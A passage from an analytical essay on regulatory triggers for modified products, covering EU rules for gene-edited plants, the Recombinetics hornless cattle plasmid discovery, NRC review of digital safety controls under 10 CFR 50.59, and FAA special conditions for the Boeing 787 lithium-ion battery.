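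The ruling was also hard to enforce because no analytical test can distinguish an edited plant from a bred one if their DNA is identical. The preamble to *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), the EU regulation that will change the rules, cites a report on this from the EU's network of GMO laboratories. An inspector would have to depend on the developer's records, or those of a foreign exporter whose government never asked how the plant was made.

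### The new European law

The EU adopted the regulation on 17 June 2026. According to the European Commission, it came into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028. Until then, edited plants remain under the old GMO rules. The Commission still has to adopt the detailed requirements for applications.

The regulation covers plants with targeted mutations and plants with genetic material from species that breeders could already cross with them. Plants with genes from any other species stay under the existing GMO legislation. The regulation treats category 1 plants as equivalent to conventional ones and exempts them from the GMO legislation once an authority has verified their status. All other plants it covers are in category 2 and still need risk assessment and authorisation.

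For targeted mutations, a category 1 plant must meet these limits:

- Each substitution or insertion may involve at most 20 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, but a deletion may be any size.
- No protein-coding sequence may have more than three such changes.
- The whole plant may have at most 20 changes for each basic set of chromosomes, so bread wheat, with six sets, may have three times as many as a plant with two.

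EUbusiness describes the law as a shift towards judging plants by their final genetic make-up rather than by how they were made. The law's numerical limits on genetic changes give developers a clear rule, but they measure the amount of change rather than the hazard. Deleting one gene could raise the level of a natural poison, while twenty other changes might have no effect. The defence of the law is that conventional breeding can make the same kinds of change without requiring a GMO assessment.

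Robinson and Antoniou (2026) argue in *Submission on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* that the criteria are inadequate by themselves. Robinson works for GMWatch, which campaigns against genetic modification, but the law's phrase "could also occur naturally" does need care. Suppose, for illustration, that a particular letter of DNA mutates in one seed in 100 million. If mutations are independent, the chance of twenty such specified mutations in the same seed is (10⁻⁸)²⁰, or 10⁻¹⁶⁰. A plant with all twenty could occur naturally only in a very weak sense. However, a breeder might still combine some of the changes by crossing plants over many generations, and an improbable plant need not be dangerous. Equivalence in the kinds of change therefore establishes less about safety than the label "equivalent" implies.

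Legislators also excluded two traits from category 1: tolerance of weedkillers and production of a known insecticidal substance. The preamble explains that tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds or heavier spraying "regardless of the breeding technique". This is an argument about the product, yet the exclusion applies only to edited plants. A conventionally bred crop with the same tolerance will not need authorisation under this law. The law therefore combines tests of method and product. A plant comes under it because of the technique used, and can be exempted from the GMO rules if it is equivalent to a conventionally bred plant, but not if it has either excluded trait.

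Opponents have focused on what consumers and farmers will know. AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) quotes Luigi Tozzi of the consumer group SAFE, who objects that products from category 1 plants will be unlabelled and untraceable. The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs' *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) notes that organic farmers still may not use these plants. The ban reflects a preference about how food is produced, which a person can reasonably hold without thinking the food unsafe. It will be hard to enforce if no laboratory can detect the method.

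The law does not cover animals. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2024) lists the lack of a European regulatory route for edited farm animals and microorganisms among the reform's limitations. According to the regulation's preamble, scientists know less about the safety of these organisms. This is another argument based on experience with a technique.

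### American exemptions and the 2024 decision

USDA at first applied its existing plant-pest rule to gene editing and told the developers of many edited plants that they needed no permit. In 2016, for example, it declined to regulate a mushroom edited with CRISPR to brown more slowly.

USDA replaced the rule in 2020 with one that exempted plants whose genetic changes conventional breeding could also achieve. A plant could qualify if it had a single deletion of any size, a single substituted DNA letter, or a gene already known in plants it could breed with. Developers could decide for themselves that a plant was exempt, as with many changes to medical devices, or they could ask USDA to confirm it.

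Farming and environmental groups sued. On 2 December 2024, a federal court in California found that USDA had not adequately justified the exemptions, and it struck down the entire rule. The court ruled on the agency's reasoning and did not find that the exempt plants were dangerous. USDA went back to its pre-2020 regulations, which used permits, notifications and petitions.

The older system was still operating two years later. Bergeson (2026), in *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*, reports that USDA's plant and animal health service announced a petition in November 2026 to release an engineered maize from regulation. The court's decision restored a trigger based partly on pest DNA, which is a worse guide to hazard than the exemptions the court removed. An edited plant with no pest DNA may also escape the older rule, whether or not breeding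 could have produced it.

### The hornless cattle

Most dairy farmers destroy the horn buds of calves so that the adult animals will not injure people or each other. The procedure is painful. Some breeds carry a natural gene variant that prevents horns. Recombinetics, a company in Minnesota, used gene editing to put this variant into cells from a dairy bull, then cloned the cells to produce two hornless bulls. The scientists who made the bulls sequenced the animals' DNA and reported in 2016 that they had found no changes away from the target site.

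Recombinetics' chief executive said in 2017 that farmyard breeding could have achieved "this same outcome" (Regalado, *Gene-edited cattle have a major screwup in their DNA*). If so, regulating by product would mean treating the bulls like any naturally hornless animal. The company had already argued that milk from such cattle was no different from ordinary milk and should not need the long approval process.

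FDA scientists discovered in 2019 that the premise was false. In *Template plasmid integration in germline genome-edited cattle*, Norris, Lee and colleagues re-examined the published sequences. At the edited site they found a second copy of the hornless variant and a plasmid, the ring of bacterial DNA that had carried the variant into the cell. The plasmid contained genes for resistance to two antibiotics. The Counter's *FDA finds a surprise in gene-edited cattle* describes the discovery as an accident, made while Alexis Norris was trying out unfinished software and needed data to run through it.

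The original check had missed the plasmid because researchers compared the bull's DNA with a reference genome for cattle, which contains no bacterial plasmid. Young and colleagues add that a common laboratory test for plasmids also failed because this one had inserted in an orientation the test could not detect. They found it easily once they compared the sequences with the plasmid itself.

Young and colleagues had also bred one of the bulls with horned cows and followed the six calves. All six were hornless, and four inherited the plasmid. The calves were healthy in veterinary examinations and blood tests. One male had an undescended testicle, but so did his father, and the condition is partly hereditary in cattle. Six calves are far too few to rule out a rare problem, but the resistance genes probably do little harm because they depend on a bacterial switch that FDA considered unlikely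 to work in a cow.

The case is strong evidence for the first two premises of the process argument. Crossing cattle does not insert a laboratory plasmid, and nobody could see the plasmid by looking at a hornless calf. The case also shows a weakness of product-based triggers in practice, because the agency has to judge whether a product is equivalent from the developer's description. Recombinetics described the animal it had intended to make. A trigger that depends on equivalence needs a test of the actual organism, and the tester needs to know the technique to know what to look for.

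It does not show that the cattle were dangerous, or that all gene editing leaves such errors. Some edits use no plasmid, and a repair template without one would have made this error impossible. *The genomes of precision edited cloned calves* describes other cattle, which were edited with CRISPR to remove three DNA letters from a different gene. Researchers detected no changes away from the target in those cattle. Two of the six calves with the plasmid error in their family inherited only the clean version of the edit, so a breeder who knew about the plasmid could easily have removed the error by continuing with those two.

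The discovery is also poor evidence that FDA's drug-approval route works, because Norris made it outside any review of an application to sell the cattle. Young and colleagues argue that the route is disproportionate, because each edit counts as a new drug and FDA recommended data from several generations. They had spent four years obtaining one generation from bulls born in 2015. Every ordinary calf has dozens of new mutations that no agency examines. Their argument about the burden of approval is persuasive, but a plasmid of about 3,900 letters is a different kind of change from those mutations, and a cheap test can find it.

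The Scientist's *Genome-Edited Hornless Cows' Offspring Are Healthy* (2019) reports that the foreign DNA derailed plans to sell the cattle in Brazil and the United States. Acceligen, a Recombinetics subsidiary, told The Counter that it now screened specifically for plasmids. In 2022, FDA reviewed two of Acceligen's edited beef cattle, whose short coats help them tolerate heat. The agency first examined data on the animals' DNA, including some unintended changes, and then decided that the cattle posed a low enough risk to be sold without full drug approval.

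## Whether a modification creates a new kind of failure: digital controls in nuclear plants

The hornless cattle looked exactly as intended but carried a stray plasmid, an error that ordinary breeding could not have caused. Similarly, when nuclear engineers replace an analogue circuit with a digital one that does the same job, the new circuit can pass every test of that job and still fail in a way the old one could not. Since 1992 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has repeatedly revised its advice on when this possibility means a plant needs NRC approval before making the change.

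Keeping the old circuits carries risks because many are wearing out and plants struggle to find approved spare parts. Digital equipment can test itself while it runs and alert operators to faults. But there is no agreed way to calculate how often its software will fail, or to rule out that every copy will fail at the same time.

### Why identical software defeats redundancy

A reactor protection system monitors conditions such as pressure and temperature and shuts the reactor down, or "trips" it, when a reading passes a set limit. A companion system, the engineered safety features actuation system, starts emergency equipment such as cooling pumps. Both systems have several separate channels that do the same job, so one broken circuit cannot disable either system.

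Suppose, with invented figures, that four channels measure pressure and the reactor trips when any two of them report that it is too high. Each channel fails to respond once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, the reactor fails to trip only when at least three channels fail at once, which happens about 4 times in a billion demands. Now suppose that all four channels run the same program, and that a fault in it stops them all from responding once in 100,000 demands. The reactor is then about 2,500 times more likely to fail to trip, and adding a fifth channel with the same program would not help.

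In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several supposedly independent channels. This can happen with analogue equipment too, for example when a technician misreads the instructions and sets all four channels wrongly. But analogue parts often fail by wearing out, at different times, so a plant will usually find one broken channel while the others still work. Software does not wear out, and any fault in it is present in every copy from the first day. The fault takes effect when the inputs reach some combination the programmer did not expect. All the channels measure the same reactor, so they may well reach that combination together, and unusual inputs are most likely during an accident.

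Testing can put an upper limit on the likelihood of software failure, but it takes many tests. A program that fails on average once in 10,000 demands will pass n random tests with probability (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, so a company needs about 30,000 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that its program fails less often than that. The tests must also resemble the demands the program would face in an accident, and most possible accidents have never happened. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guideline on Licensing Digital Upgrades* (2002), which the industry wrote for plant operators, states that there is "no consensus method for determining the likelihood of malfunction of software".

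### The eight criteria of 10 CFR 50.59

The owner of a nuclear plant describes it and analyses possible accidents in a safety analysis report, which NRC relies on when it licenses the plant. A rule known by its number, 10 CFR 50.59, lets the owner change what the report describes without asking NRC first. The rule dates from 1962, according to NRC's *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2000). In its present form, the owner needs approval if the change would do any of the following:

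1. increase the frequency of an accident more than minimally;
2. increase the likelihood of a malfunction of equipment important to safety more than minimally;
3. increase the consequences of an accident more than minimally;
4. increase the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally;
5. create the possibility of an accident of a different type;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result;
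7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material;
8. depart from the method of evaluation that the report uses in its safety analyses.

If a change meets even one criterion, NRC must grant a licence amendment before the owner goes ahead. Otherwise the owner makes the change and keeps a written explanation for inspectors. As with modified medical devices, the company decides first, and the agency may not see the decision until later. NRC's *Clarification on Endorsement of Nuclear Energy Institute Guidance in Designing Digital Upgrades* (2018) describes the rule as "a threshold for regulatory review, not a determination of safety". A safe change may therefore still need approval, and the owner must meet every other safety requirement even when approval isn't needed.

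The baseline is the plant's own report, which is a better reference point than a competitor's product because somebody has analysed how that plant behaves when things break. But owners update the report as they change the plant, so a series of minimal increases could add up, as they can along a chain of predicates.

Most of the argument about digital controls has concerned the sixth criterion. A malfunction is a failure of equipment to do what the report says it should, and the result is what follows from that failure. For example, a motor-driven valve might stick shut because of a software fault instead of a burnt-out motor. If the report already evaluates that valve sticking shut, the result is the same even though the cause is new. The result is different if the same fault shuts the valves in two separate cooling lines and the report assumed that one line would always work.

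Before the NRC revised the rule in 1999, a change raised an "unreviewed safety question" and needed approval if it might create a malfunction "of a different type" or cause any increase in the probability or consequences of an accident.

### The 1992 draft

In August 1992, NRC staff proposed to treat essentially all safety-related digital replacements as unreviewed safety questions. NRC's *Use of NUMARC/EPRI TR-102348, Guideline on Licensing Digital Upgrades* (1995), usually known as Generic Letter 95-02, explains why. The staff had studied digital replacements at several plants, as well as failures of digital equipment inside and outside the nuclear industry. The first of their six concerns was the use of the same software in redundant channels. Others included greater sensitivity to electromagnetic interference, poor control over the tools used to alter software, and commercial electronics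 that suppliers had not properly checked for nuclear use.

For common-cause failure, the reasoning behind the draft can be set out like this:

1. Any program may contain a fault, and nobody can show how unlikely it is to take effect.
2. The same fault could disable every channel that runs the program.
3. The plant's safety report does not evaluate the loss of all those channels at once.
4. If a change may create a malfunction that the report does not evaluate, NRC must review it first.

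Conclusion: NRC must review every safety-related digital replacement first.

The following month, TU Electric, a Texas utility, objected in its *Comments on Proposed Generic Communication NRC Generic Letter* (1992). It called the position "overly conservative" and predicted a bottleneck that would keep current technology out of existing plants. The company agreed that software was central to a digital system, but pointed out that analogue circuits had once raised similar concerns, which the industry had dealt with through design reviews, guidance and administrative controls. It also cited the successful use of digital safety systems abroad and recommended that NRC learn from the Canadian, French and Japanese regulators.

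The comparison with analogue circuits fairly answers the concerns about interference and poorly checked parts, which good engineering can reduce in either technology. It is a weaker answer to the concern about shared software, because a design review can find faults but cannot show that none remain. A few years of foreign operation without a common-cause failure is encouraging, but protection systems have to respond to accidents so rarely that those years provide little evidence about a fault that appears once in 100,000 demands. TU Electric also praised the French utility's design reviews and controls, so its best example was a case of careful review, though not necessarily by a regulator before every installation.

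A better objection to the draft concerns its third premise. Many safety-related devices are simple, and the report may already assume that they fail completely. A digital pressure recorder that goes blank leaves operators no worse off than an analogue one that jams.

### Doubt counts as novelty

In April 1995, NRC dropped its blanket position that using software by itself raised an unreviewed safety question. It accepted an industry guideline, with clarifications, for deciding which upgrades needed approval. The owner had to consider software failure, including common-cause failure, as a possible new malfunction. The owner could go ahead without approval if software failure could not cause a different type of malfunction from those in the plant's safety analysis report and no other criterion applied.

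The NRC kept the fourth premise and made it explicit. An owner who was unsure whether a change might create a new type of malfunction, or increase the probability or consequences of an old one, had to conclude that it might. The exception was uncertainty about how much better the digital system would be. If an engineer was sure that a new voltage regulator was more reliable than the old one, not knowing whether it would fail half as often or a tenth as often did not trigger a review. An engineer who could not tell whether the new regulator was more or less reliable, or who had not assessed the question, had to seek approval.

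This rule puts the burden of doubt on the company, which knows most about the equipment and wants to make the change. But some doubt about the likelihood of software failure remains for almost any program, so a rule applied only to likelihood would have had the same effect as the 1992 draft. The rule could separate simple upgrades from serious ones because the company could also consider the effects of a failure. With a simple device, an engineer may know what will happen if the software fails without knowing how often it will fail.

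The NRC expected that it would probably still need to review replacements of the reactor protection system or the engineered safety features system. It also asked owners to write down the reasoning behind their engineering judgements, especially about software reliability, where there was no agreed method that a later reader could check.

### The high-pressure trip

Whether a failure is new depends on which equipment an engineer analyses. Under the industry guideline, owners were to look for new failures at "system level", which could mean the entire protection system or even the plant. In 1995 the NRC ruled that "system" meant the digital equipment the owner was installing. Its example was a plant upgrading the part of the trip system that responds to high pressure.

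Suppose the plant replaces the high-pressure circuits in all four channels with digital modules that run the same program. An engineer who analyses the whole trip system might reason that if all the modules fail, they will not detect a rise in pressure, but the temperature or neutron readings will soon pass their own limits and trip the reactor. The system still does its job, so there is no new type of malfunction. An engineer who analyses the high-pressure function finds that the same failure disables it completely, whereas the safety report considered the loss of only one of its channels. On this analysis, the malfunction is of a different type and the plant needs approval.

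NRC's reading makes review more likely, and the wording of the rule supports that reading, since it referred to a malfunction of the equipment and did not mention the system around it. The reading also has a good safety basis, because the temperature trip protects the plant from a failed pressure trip only while the two are independent. One of the staff's concerns in 1992 was that some digital designs affect trips that are meant to back each other up. If the new modules also process the temperature signal, the backup may fail with them. An engineer who starts from the whole system can assume the backup will work and never check whether it depends on the same modules.

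But the narrow reading also counts failures that the plant can easily withstand. NRC also limited the scope of the analysis. If an owner replaced the whole trip system, the analysis had to cover all of the new digital system, but not all the controls for the pumps and valves that it activates. As with nanomaterials, the level of description could determine the answer before anyone estimated the harm.

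### The National Research Council's report

In 1997, a committee of the National Research Council, an independent body that advises the US government, published *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, a study requested by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The committee supported NRC's view that common-cause software failure was credible and that plants needed defences against it. It was sceptical of one popular defence, having different teams write different programs for the same task. It knew of no generally applicable way to measure how independently two such programs would fail, and warned that using different programming languages or suppliers does not guarantee independence.

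An experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986 explains the scepticism. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. Most versions were very reliable, but two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, far more than would be expected if they failed independently. On two of those cases, eight versions failed. People find the same parts of a problem hard and make related mistakes. Performing the task in a different way, such as tripping the reactor on temperature as well as pressure, is therefore usually a better defence than writing two versions of the pressure program.

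The committee was more hopeful about estimating likelihood. Most members thought random testing and expert judgement could bound the probability of software failure well enough for a plant's risk analysis, but one disagreed. The dispute matters for 10 CFR 50.59 because an owner who can defend a low estimate can answer the first premise of the 1992 argument and need not rely on the effects of a failure being familiar.

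### The relaxed rule and the 2002 guideline

The revised rule took effect in March 2001. It let owners make changes that increased risk only minimally, and replaced "a malfunction of a different type" with "a malfunction with a different result". The new wording made sense for pumps and pipes but was hard to apply to software, because an owner who cannot calculate the likelihood of a software fault cannot easily show that an increase in risk is minimal.

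Under the Nuclear Energy Institute's 2002 guideline, which replaced the industry's earlier one, owners were to judge a digital failure by its possible effects at system level. They were to leave software failure out of the 50.59 evaluation if its likelihood was "sufficiently low". This meant much less likely than the single failures in the safety report, and about as likely as common causes of failure not covered in the report, such as design flaws and errors in maintenance or calibration. For the most important systems, owners also had to analyse whether the plant could cope if the software failed in every channel.

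An owner cannot count failures of a program that has never run in a reactor, so the guideline compares their likelihood with that of failures engineers already tolerate, such as maintenance errors. This is consistent, since it would be odd to worry about a software fault that is no more likely than a technician's mistake. But safety reports leave out maintenance errors largely because other rules on quality and training are supposed to control them, not because somebody has measured their frequency and found it negligible. Their likelihood is therefore a poor benchmark for that of software faults, which is also unmeasured.

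The NRC endorsed the guideline in November 2002 with a reservation, which its *Update to the Staff Endorsement* (2017) repeats. The staff saw no agreed way to determine how likely software malfunctions were in complex replacements, particularly of the protection and safety features systems, and thought such malfunctions might have consequences the safety report had not analysed. They considered it "likely" that these replacements would still need prior review.

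### Shearon Harris

In spring 2012 the owner of the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina replaced circuit boards in its solid state protection system. These boards combine signals from the channels and, when needed, trip the reactor or start emergency equipment. The old boards used fixed logic, while the new ones, from Westinghouse, used programmable logic devices, whose functions depend on a data file loaded into their memory.

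The owner concluded that the change did not need a formal evaluation against the eight criteria. Inspectors questioned this in 2013, and NRC's *Shearon Harris Nuclear Power Plant Unit 1* (2013) describes their findings. The company had failed to recognise that the boards used software. Westinghouse's analysis of how the boards could fail did not consider software faults, and commercial suppliers had designed and programmed the boards with methods that did not meet the guideline's quality standard. The supplier's manual warned that the software could fail when maintenance staff used a communication port, but inspectors found no sign that the company had evaluated this warning.

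After the inspectors raised questions, the owner did a formal evaluation and again decided that it needed no approval. It relied on criteria that can exempt a thoroughly tested device from further analysis for common-cause failure. NRC replied that it had written those criteria for its own staff to use when reviewing licence applications, and that an owner could not use them to avoid applying. Because one software fault could disable both redundant safety trains, the modification created the possibility of a malfunction with a different result, so the sixth criterion required a licence amendment.

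The plant misclassified the change as incremental when the rule required it to seek review. The mistake began with the question of whether to describe a programmable device as software. Such a device carries the hazard that makes software different, because one wrong line in the data file would be copied to every board. But an engineer could reasonably say that, once loaded, the device behaves like fixed logic and does not run a program the way a computer does. NRC's later inspection advice, *Digital Instrumentation and Controls* (2024), removes the ambiguity by defining "software" to include logic that engineers create with software-based tools.

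The boards caused no problems at the plant. NRC rated the finding as having very low safety significance and issued the mildest category of violation. The boards had passed functional tests, and the owner judged the system fit to keep operating while it prepared an application. The case is evidence that an owner can misapply the rule to one of the most important systems in a reactor. It does not establish whether the boards were safe, even though they went about a year without a failure.

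### Susquehanna

The Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, by contrast, had numerous shutdowns and power reductions while it was introducing a digital system to control feedwater, the water that replaces what the reactor boils off, the NRC reports. The plant was not found to have misclassified the change.

In August 2011, Unit 2 was at full power when staff tested the water-level channels for the first time since the upgrade. The turbine should have tripped only if two of three channels showed a high level. Someone had connected an internal wire incorrectly, so a signal from one channel tripped the turbine, and the reactor shut down. An electrician could have made the same installation error with analogue equipment.

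The failure on 9 November 2012 was more distinctively digital. One of the control system's two network switches locked up in a data storm, which is so much traffic that a network can't carry useful messages. Operators lost control of the water level and shut the reactor down by hand. An analogue controller with its own wires can't fail this way because it doesn't use a network, so the upgrade introduced a new cause of failure.

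Even so, NRC faulted the plant for not evaluating operating experience, because the industry had received warnings about the problem since April 2007. By 2012 data storms were a known hazard of networked controls, and the owner could have designed against them without a licence review. A review might have caught the omission, but whether one is needed depends on the eight criteria. Safety reports have long analysed the loss of feedwater control, though it can still shut down a reactor when the cause is new.

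Anyone who judged the rule by counting shutdowns would include Susquehanna and miss Shearon Harris, where the misclassification caused no event at all.

### The 2018 supplement

Inspectors kept finding inconsistent and poorly documented evaluations, partly because owners were applying a demanding analysis, which NRC had developed for protection systems, to much less important equipment. NRC published draft advice in July 2017, rewrote it substantially after comments, and issued the final version in May 2018 as a supplement to its 2002 endorsement.

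The NRC now explained how an owner could conclude that the likelihood of failure was "sufficiently low" without calculating a probability. The owner qualitatively assesses three things: the design's features, the quality of the development process, and experience with the same hardware and software elsewhere. Strength in one can make up for weakness in another. For example, a simple device that engineers can test very thoroughly may need little operating history. The experience has to come from equipment with a similar structure in similar conditions, so ten years of reliable operation in an air-conditioned office would not count for much in a hot pump room.

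If the owner concludes that the likelihood of a failure is "sufficiently low", it need not consider the failure's effects under 10 CFR 50.59. Otherwise, the owner must work out what the failure would do and compare the result with the safety report. The NRC listed changes that plants could probably make without approval, including digital relays and recorders, circuit breakers with digital parts, and controls for chillers and for equipment that supports emergency diesel generators.

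These changes are straightforward only if they do not connect separate channels or systems. When an owner combines two functions in one digital device, a single failure that used to disable one can disable both. Shared networks, power supplies and display screens have a similar effect. A change that reduces the redundancy or independence of safety equipment needs approval even if the software is good. This part of the advice is more convincing than the part on scoring likelihood, because an engineer can trace connections on a drawing.

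This method fits awkwardly with the 1995 rule that uncertainty about a new malfunction leads to review. NRC did not withdraw the rule, but it now accepted documented judgement as a way to end the uncertainty. The method depends on that judgement being honest, yet the owner who makes it avoids a long licensing process by concluding that no review is needed. NRC's safeguard is a record detailed enough for an independent reader to check. NRC also did not intend the supplement for replacements of the protection and safety features systems or their internal logic, which it said would probably involve additional considerations.

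### What counts as a different result

NRC's 2020 regulatory guide changed how owners could judge the effects of a failure. A safety analysis usually has acceptance criteria, such as a maximum pressure that the reactor's coolant system must not exceed. Under the guide, an owner could establish that a malfunction did not have a different result by showing that the plant would still meet all of these criteria.

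Suppose the pressure limit is 100 units and the predicted peak in the safety report is 90 after a certain malfunction. If a software fault in the new controls could raise the peak to 97, the conclusion that pressure stays below the limit would still hold, so the owner would not need approval under the sixth criterion.

This is very different from the 1995 position, which required the owner to look at the digital equipment itself. Part of the shift comes from the rule, which is now based on results instead of types of malfunction. The new test is also closer to a safety agency's main concern, which is whether the plant still protects the public. But under this test, several changes could each use up part of the margin between 90 and 100 without NRC reviewing any of them.

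NRC's second condition, meant to guard against the most serious misuse, is that the change must not invalidate the basic assumptions of the earlier evaluations. These include the assumptions that a single failure will not disable redundant equipment and that the protection system will perform the functions credited in the analysis. The four identical pressure modules could therefore still need approval even if a calculation showed that pressure would stay below the limit. The owner must also take the acceptance criteria from the plant's own safety report or licensing documents, and cannot substitute more convenient ones.

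NRC has since made more use of risk estimates. In 2023 its commissioners allowed applicants to use them to justify their defences against common-cause software failure, where earlier policy had relied on fixed requirements for backup. NRC released *Protecting Against Hazards from Common Causes in Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2026), a two-volume draft, in March. In June, NRC (2026) endorsed a risk-informed alternative to the criteria of 10 CFR 50.59 for evaluating changes to a plant. Judging a change by its effect on overall risk is sensible in principle, because it keeps owners from spending years on failures that contribute little to it. But with digital controls, the estimate must include some figure or judgement for software failure, on which there was no consensus in 2002.

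### Upgrades that waited

Plant operators have delayed digital upgrades partly because they did not know how NRC would treat the changes. The Nuclear Energy Institute reported in 2002 that licensing uncertainties had "led several plant operators to postpone planned upgrades". It did not name the plants or say how long the delays lasted, and it represents companies that wanted easier approval. Operators have other reasons to wait, since a new control system is expensive and they can install much of it only while the reactor is shut down.

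NRC's own documents support the claim, however. In its analysis of the case for the 2020 guide, NRC wrote that new guidance would reduce "current regulatory uncertainty" over digital changes. It had issued Generic Letter 95-02 about 25 years earlier to help resolve the same problem.

Even owners who accepted that they needed approval had a long wait. Duke Energy applied in January 2008 to install digital protection and safety features systems at its Oconee plant in South Carolina, and the NRC approved them two years later. Oconee was the first operating American plant to make such a complete conversion. An owner who expects a two-year wait has a reason to repair old circuits instead, though two years may be reasonable for the first review of a system that has to work in an accident.

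Neither the NRC nor the industry can show whether the delays made the plants safer or more dangerous, because there is no agreed estimate for digital failures that affect several channels at once. An ageing analogue board may fail more often than its digital replacement, but each failure is likely to affect one channel and follow a pattern that engineers know. A failure in the replacement may affect more channels.

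### The 2026 draft

On 20 November 2026 NRC published a notice proposing to revise both its 2002 endorsement of the industry guideline and the 2018 supplement, and gave the public 30 days to comment (docket NRC-2026-5248). According to Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026), the draft removes language that owners had taken to rule out changing the reactor protection and safety features systems under 10 CFR 50.59. NRC said this language "gave a mistaken impression". It wants owners to have a clearer path to digital upgrades of the systems that matter most for safety.

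The NRC is right that it never prohibited these changes. Its staff said in 1995 and 2002 that they would probably need review, and in 2018 the agency said that the supplement was not directed at them. But owners who took these statements as a prohibition were not far wrong. They had heard for more than twenty years that such changes would probably need approval, and the NRC had found Shearon Harris in violation of the rule for going ahead without it. A company that knows this will sensibly apply for approval or do nothing.

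The staff made their prediction because they knew of no agreed method for determining the likelihood of software malfunctions in complex systems, and because they thought the consequences might be new. Deleting the prediction resolves neither problem. The eight criteria stay the same, so the owner of a plant like Shearon Harris would still have to show that a fault common to all the boards was sufficiently unlikely, or that the safety report already covered its result. The owner would have to make most of that argument in the qualitative assessment, which Headwaters Wire reports is meant to address common-cause software failure.

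A mistaken assessment of a digital recorder means a blank screen, but a mistaken assessment of the boards that trip the reactor could mean that the plant does not shut down when it should. NRC might not read that assessment until after the boards were in service, when an inspector chose it from the files. The draft would be easier to defend if it required owners to send NRC their assessments for these two systems before installation, even where they did not need approval. NRC could then object to weak arguments in time and would learn how often owners make them.

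## Whether an aircraft feature is novel: batteries and flight control software

The owner of a nuclear plant compares a change with the plant's safety report, while American aviation law uses two comparisons. The first is between a design feature and the existing rules, and the second is between a modified aircraft and its predecessor. A feature can be new by the first comparison and a minor change by the second. The Boeing 787's battery and the Boeing 737 MAX's flight control software are the best-documented failures of the first and second comparisons, respectively.

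### Two tests with different baselines

The FAA approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate once the maker shows that the design meets the airworthiness standards. Under 14 CFR 21.16, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the FAA writes special conditions if those standards are inadequate or inappropriate "because of a novel or unusual design feature". Special conditions are extra requirements for one design, meant to make it as safe as the existing standards would make an ordinary one. The FAA therefore has to find both that the feature is novel or unusual and that it makes the standards inadequate or inappropriate. A novel seat that the existing crash and fire tests can assess needs no special conditions.

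The changed product rule, 14 CFR 21.101, covers aircraft that a maker develops from an older model. The rule's text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Designation of applicable regulations*, starts from the position that the change and the areas it affects must meet the standards in force when the maker applies. The maker may use older standards for:

- a change that the FAA finds is not significant;
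- any part of the aircraft that the change does not affect;
- an affected part for which the newer standard would add little to safety or would be impractical.

A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certificate no longer hold. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes requiring a new type certificate* requires a new certificate only for changes so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate nearly everything again.

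FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) explains that the agency needed the rule partly because incremental changes had added up to significant differences from the original product, as can also happen along a chain of medical devices. The FAA must now judge each change together with all relevant earlier ones.

The two tests can give different results for the same aircraft. When a company fitted lithium battery systems to existing Airbus A330s, the aircraft were still A330s, but the FAA wrote special conditions for the batteries (FAA's *Special Conditions* (2009)). The agency also proposed special conditions for a Cessna 525, a small business jet, when another firm wanted to add winglets and an automatic system to reduce the load on the wings (FAA's *Special Conditions*). Conversely, replacing an old aircraft's piston engines with turboprops would probably be a significant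 change, although the standards have covered turboprops for decades.

The changed product rule allows for this disagreement. If a change to an existing aircraft includes a novel feature that current standards do not address, the maker must meet special conditions for it, however old the rest of the design is. But the FAA can apply this test only if somebody notices the feature and tells the agency what it does.

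### A battery the FAA recognised as novel

Boeing told the FAA in September 2004 that it wanted to use lithium-ion technology for the 787's main battery and for the battery that starts its auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity. Lithium-ion batteries are light for the energy they store, but a damaged or overheated cell can enter thermal runaway, in which heat speeds up the reactions that produce it.

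FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) explains why the existing rules were not enough for lithium-ion batteries. Most of the rules dated from 1965 or earlier, and the FAA had added to them in the 1970s after a series of nickel-cadmium battery fires. Lithium-ion cells were more prone to thermal runaway than older types, and some contained a flammable liquid. The FAA wrote nine conditions, similar to those it had adopted for the Airbus A380 the year before. The second required the battery design to prevent any self-sustaining, uncontrolled rise in temperature or pressure.

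On 7 January 2013, a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston. The passengers and crew had already left, and one firefighter received minor injuries. Nine days later, a battery failed on an All Nippon Airways 787 flying over Japan, and the pilots made an emergency landing. The FAA then grounded the American 787 fleet.

Boeing had estimated that a cell would vent, releasing hot gas or liquid, about once in 10 million flight hours. According to NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the worldwide fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours when the second battery failed. Boeing's estimate implied about 0.005 such events in that time, but there had been two. The observed rate was nearly 400 times the estimate, or nearly 200 times if the estimate applied separately to each of the aircraft's two batteries. Although two events are too few to establish the true rate, they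 are enough to reject an estimate this low.

### Where the estimate came from

GS Yuasa, the Japanese company that made the battery, had about 14,000 industrial cells of similar design in service, and none had failed. A record without failures can support a low estimate of the failure rate if it is long enough. If an eight-cell battery vents once in 10 million hours, each cell vents on average once in 80 million hours. It takes about 240 million cell-hours without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that. The industrial cells would have accumulated this in about two years, so there may have been enough data to support the estimate.

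Industrial batteries were a weak basis for comparison. GS Yuasa treated industrial and aircraft use as similar, but the NTSB found no documented analysis comparing how heavily each battery would be used or in what environment. Aircraft batteries undergo altitude changes that industrial ones do not. Conditions in an aircraft could cause failures that the industrial cells had never shown, and more industrial data would not have revealed them.

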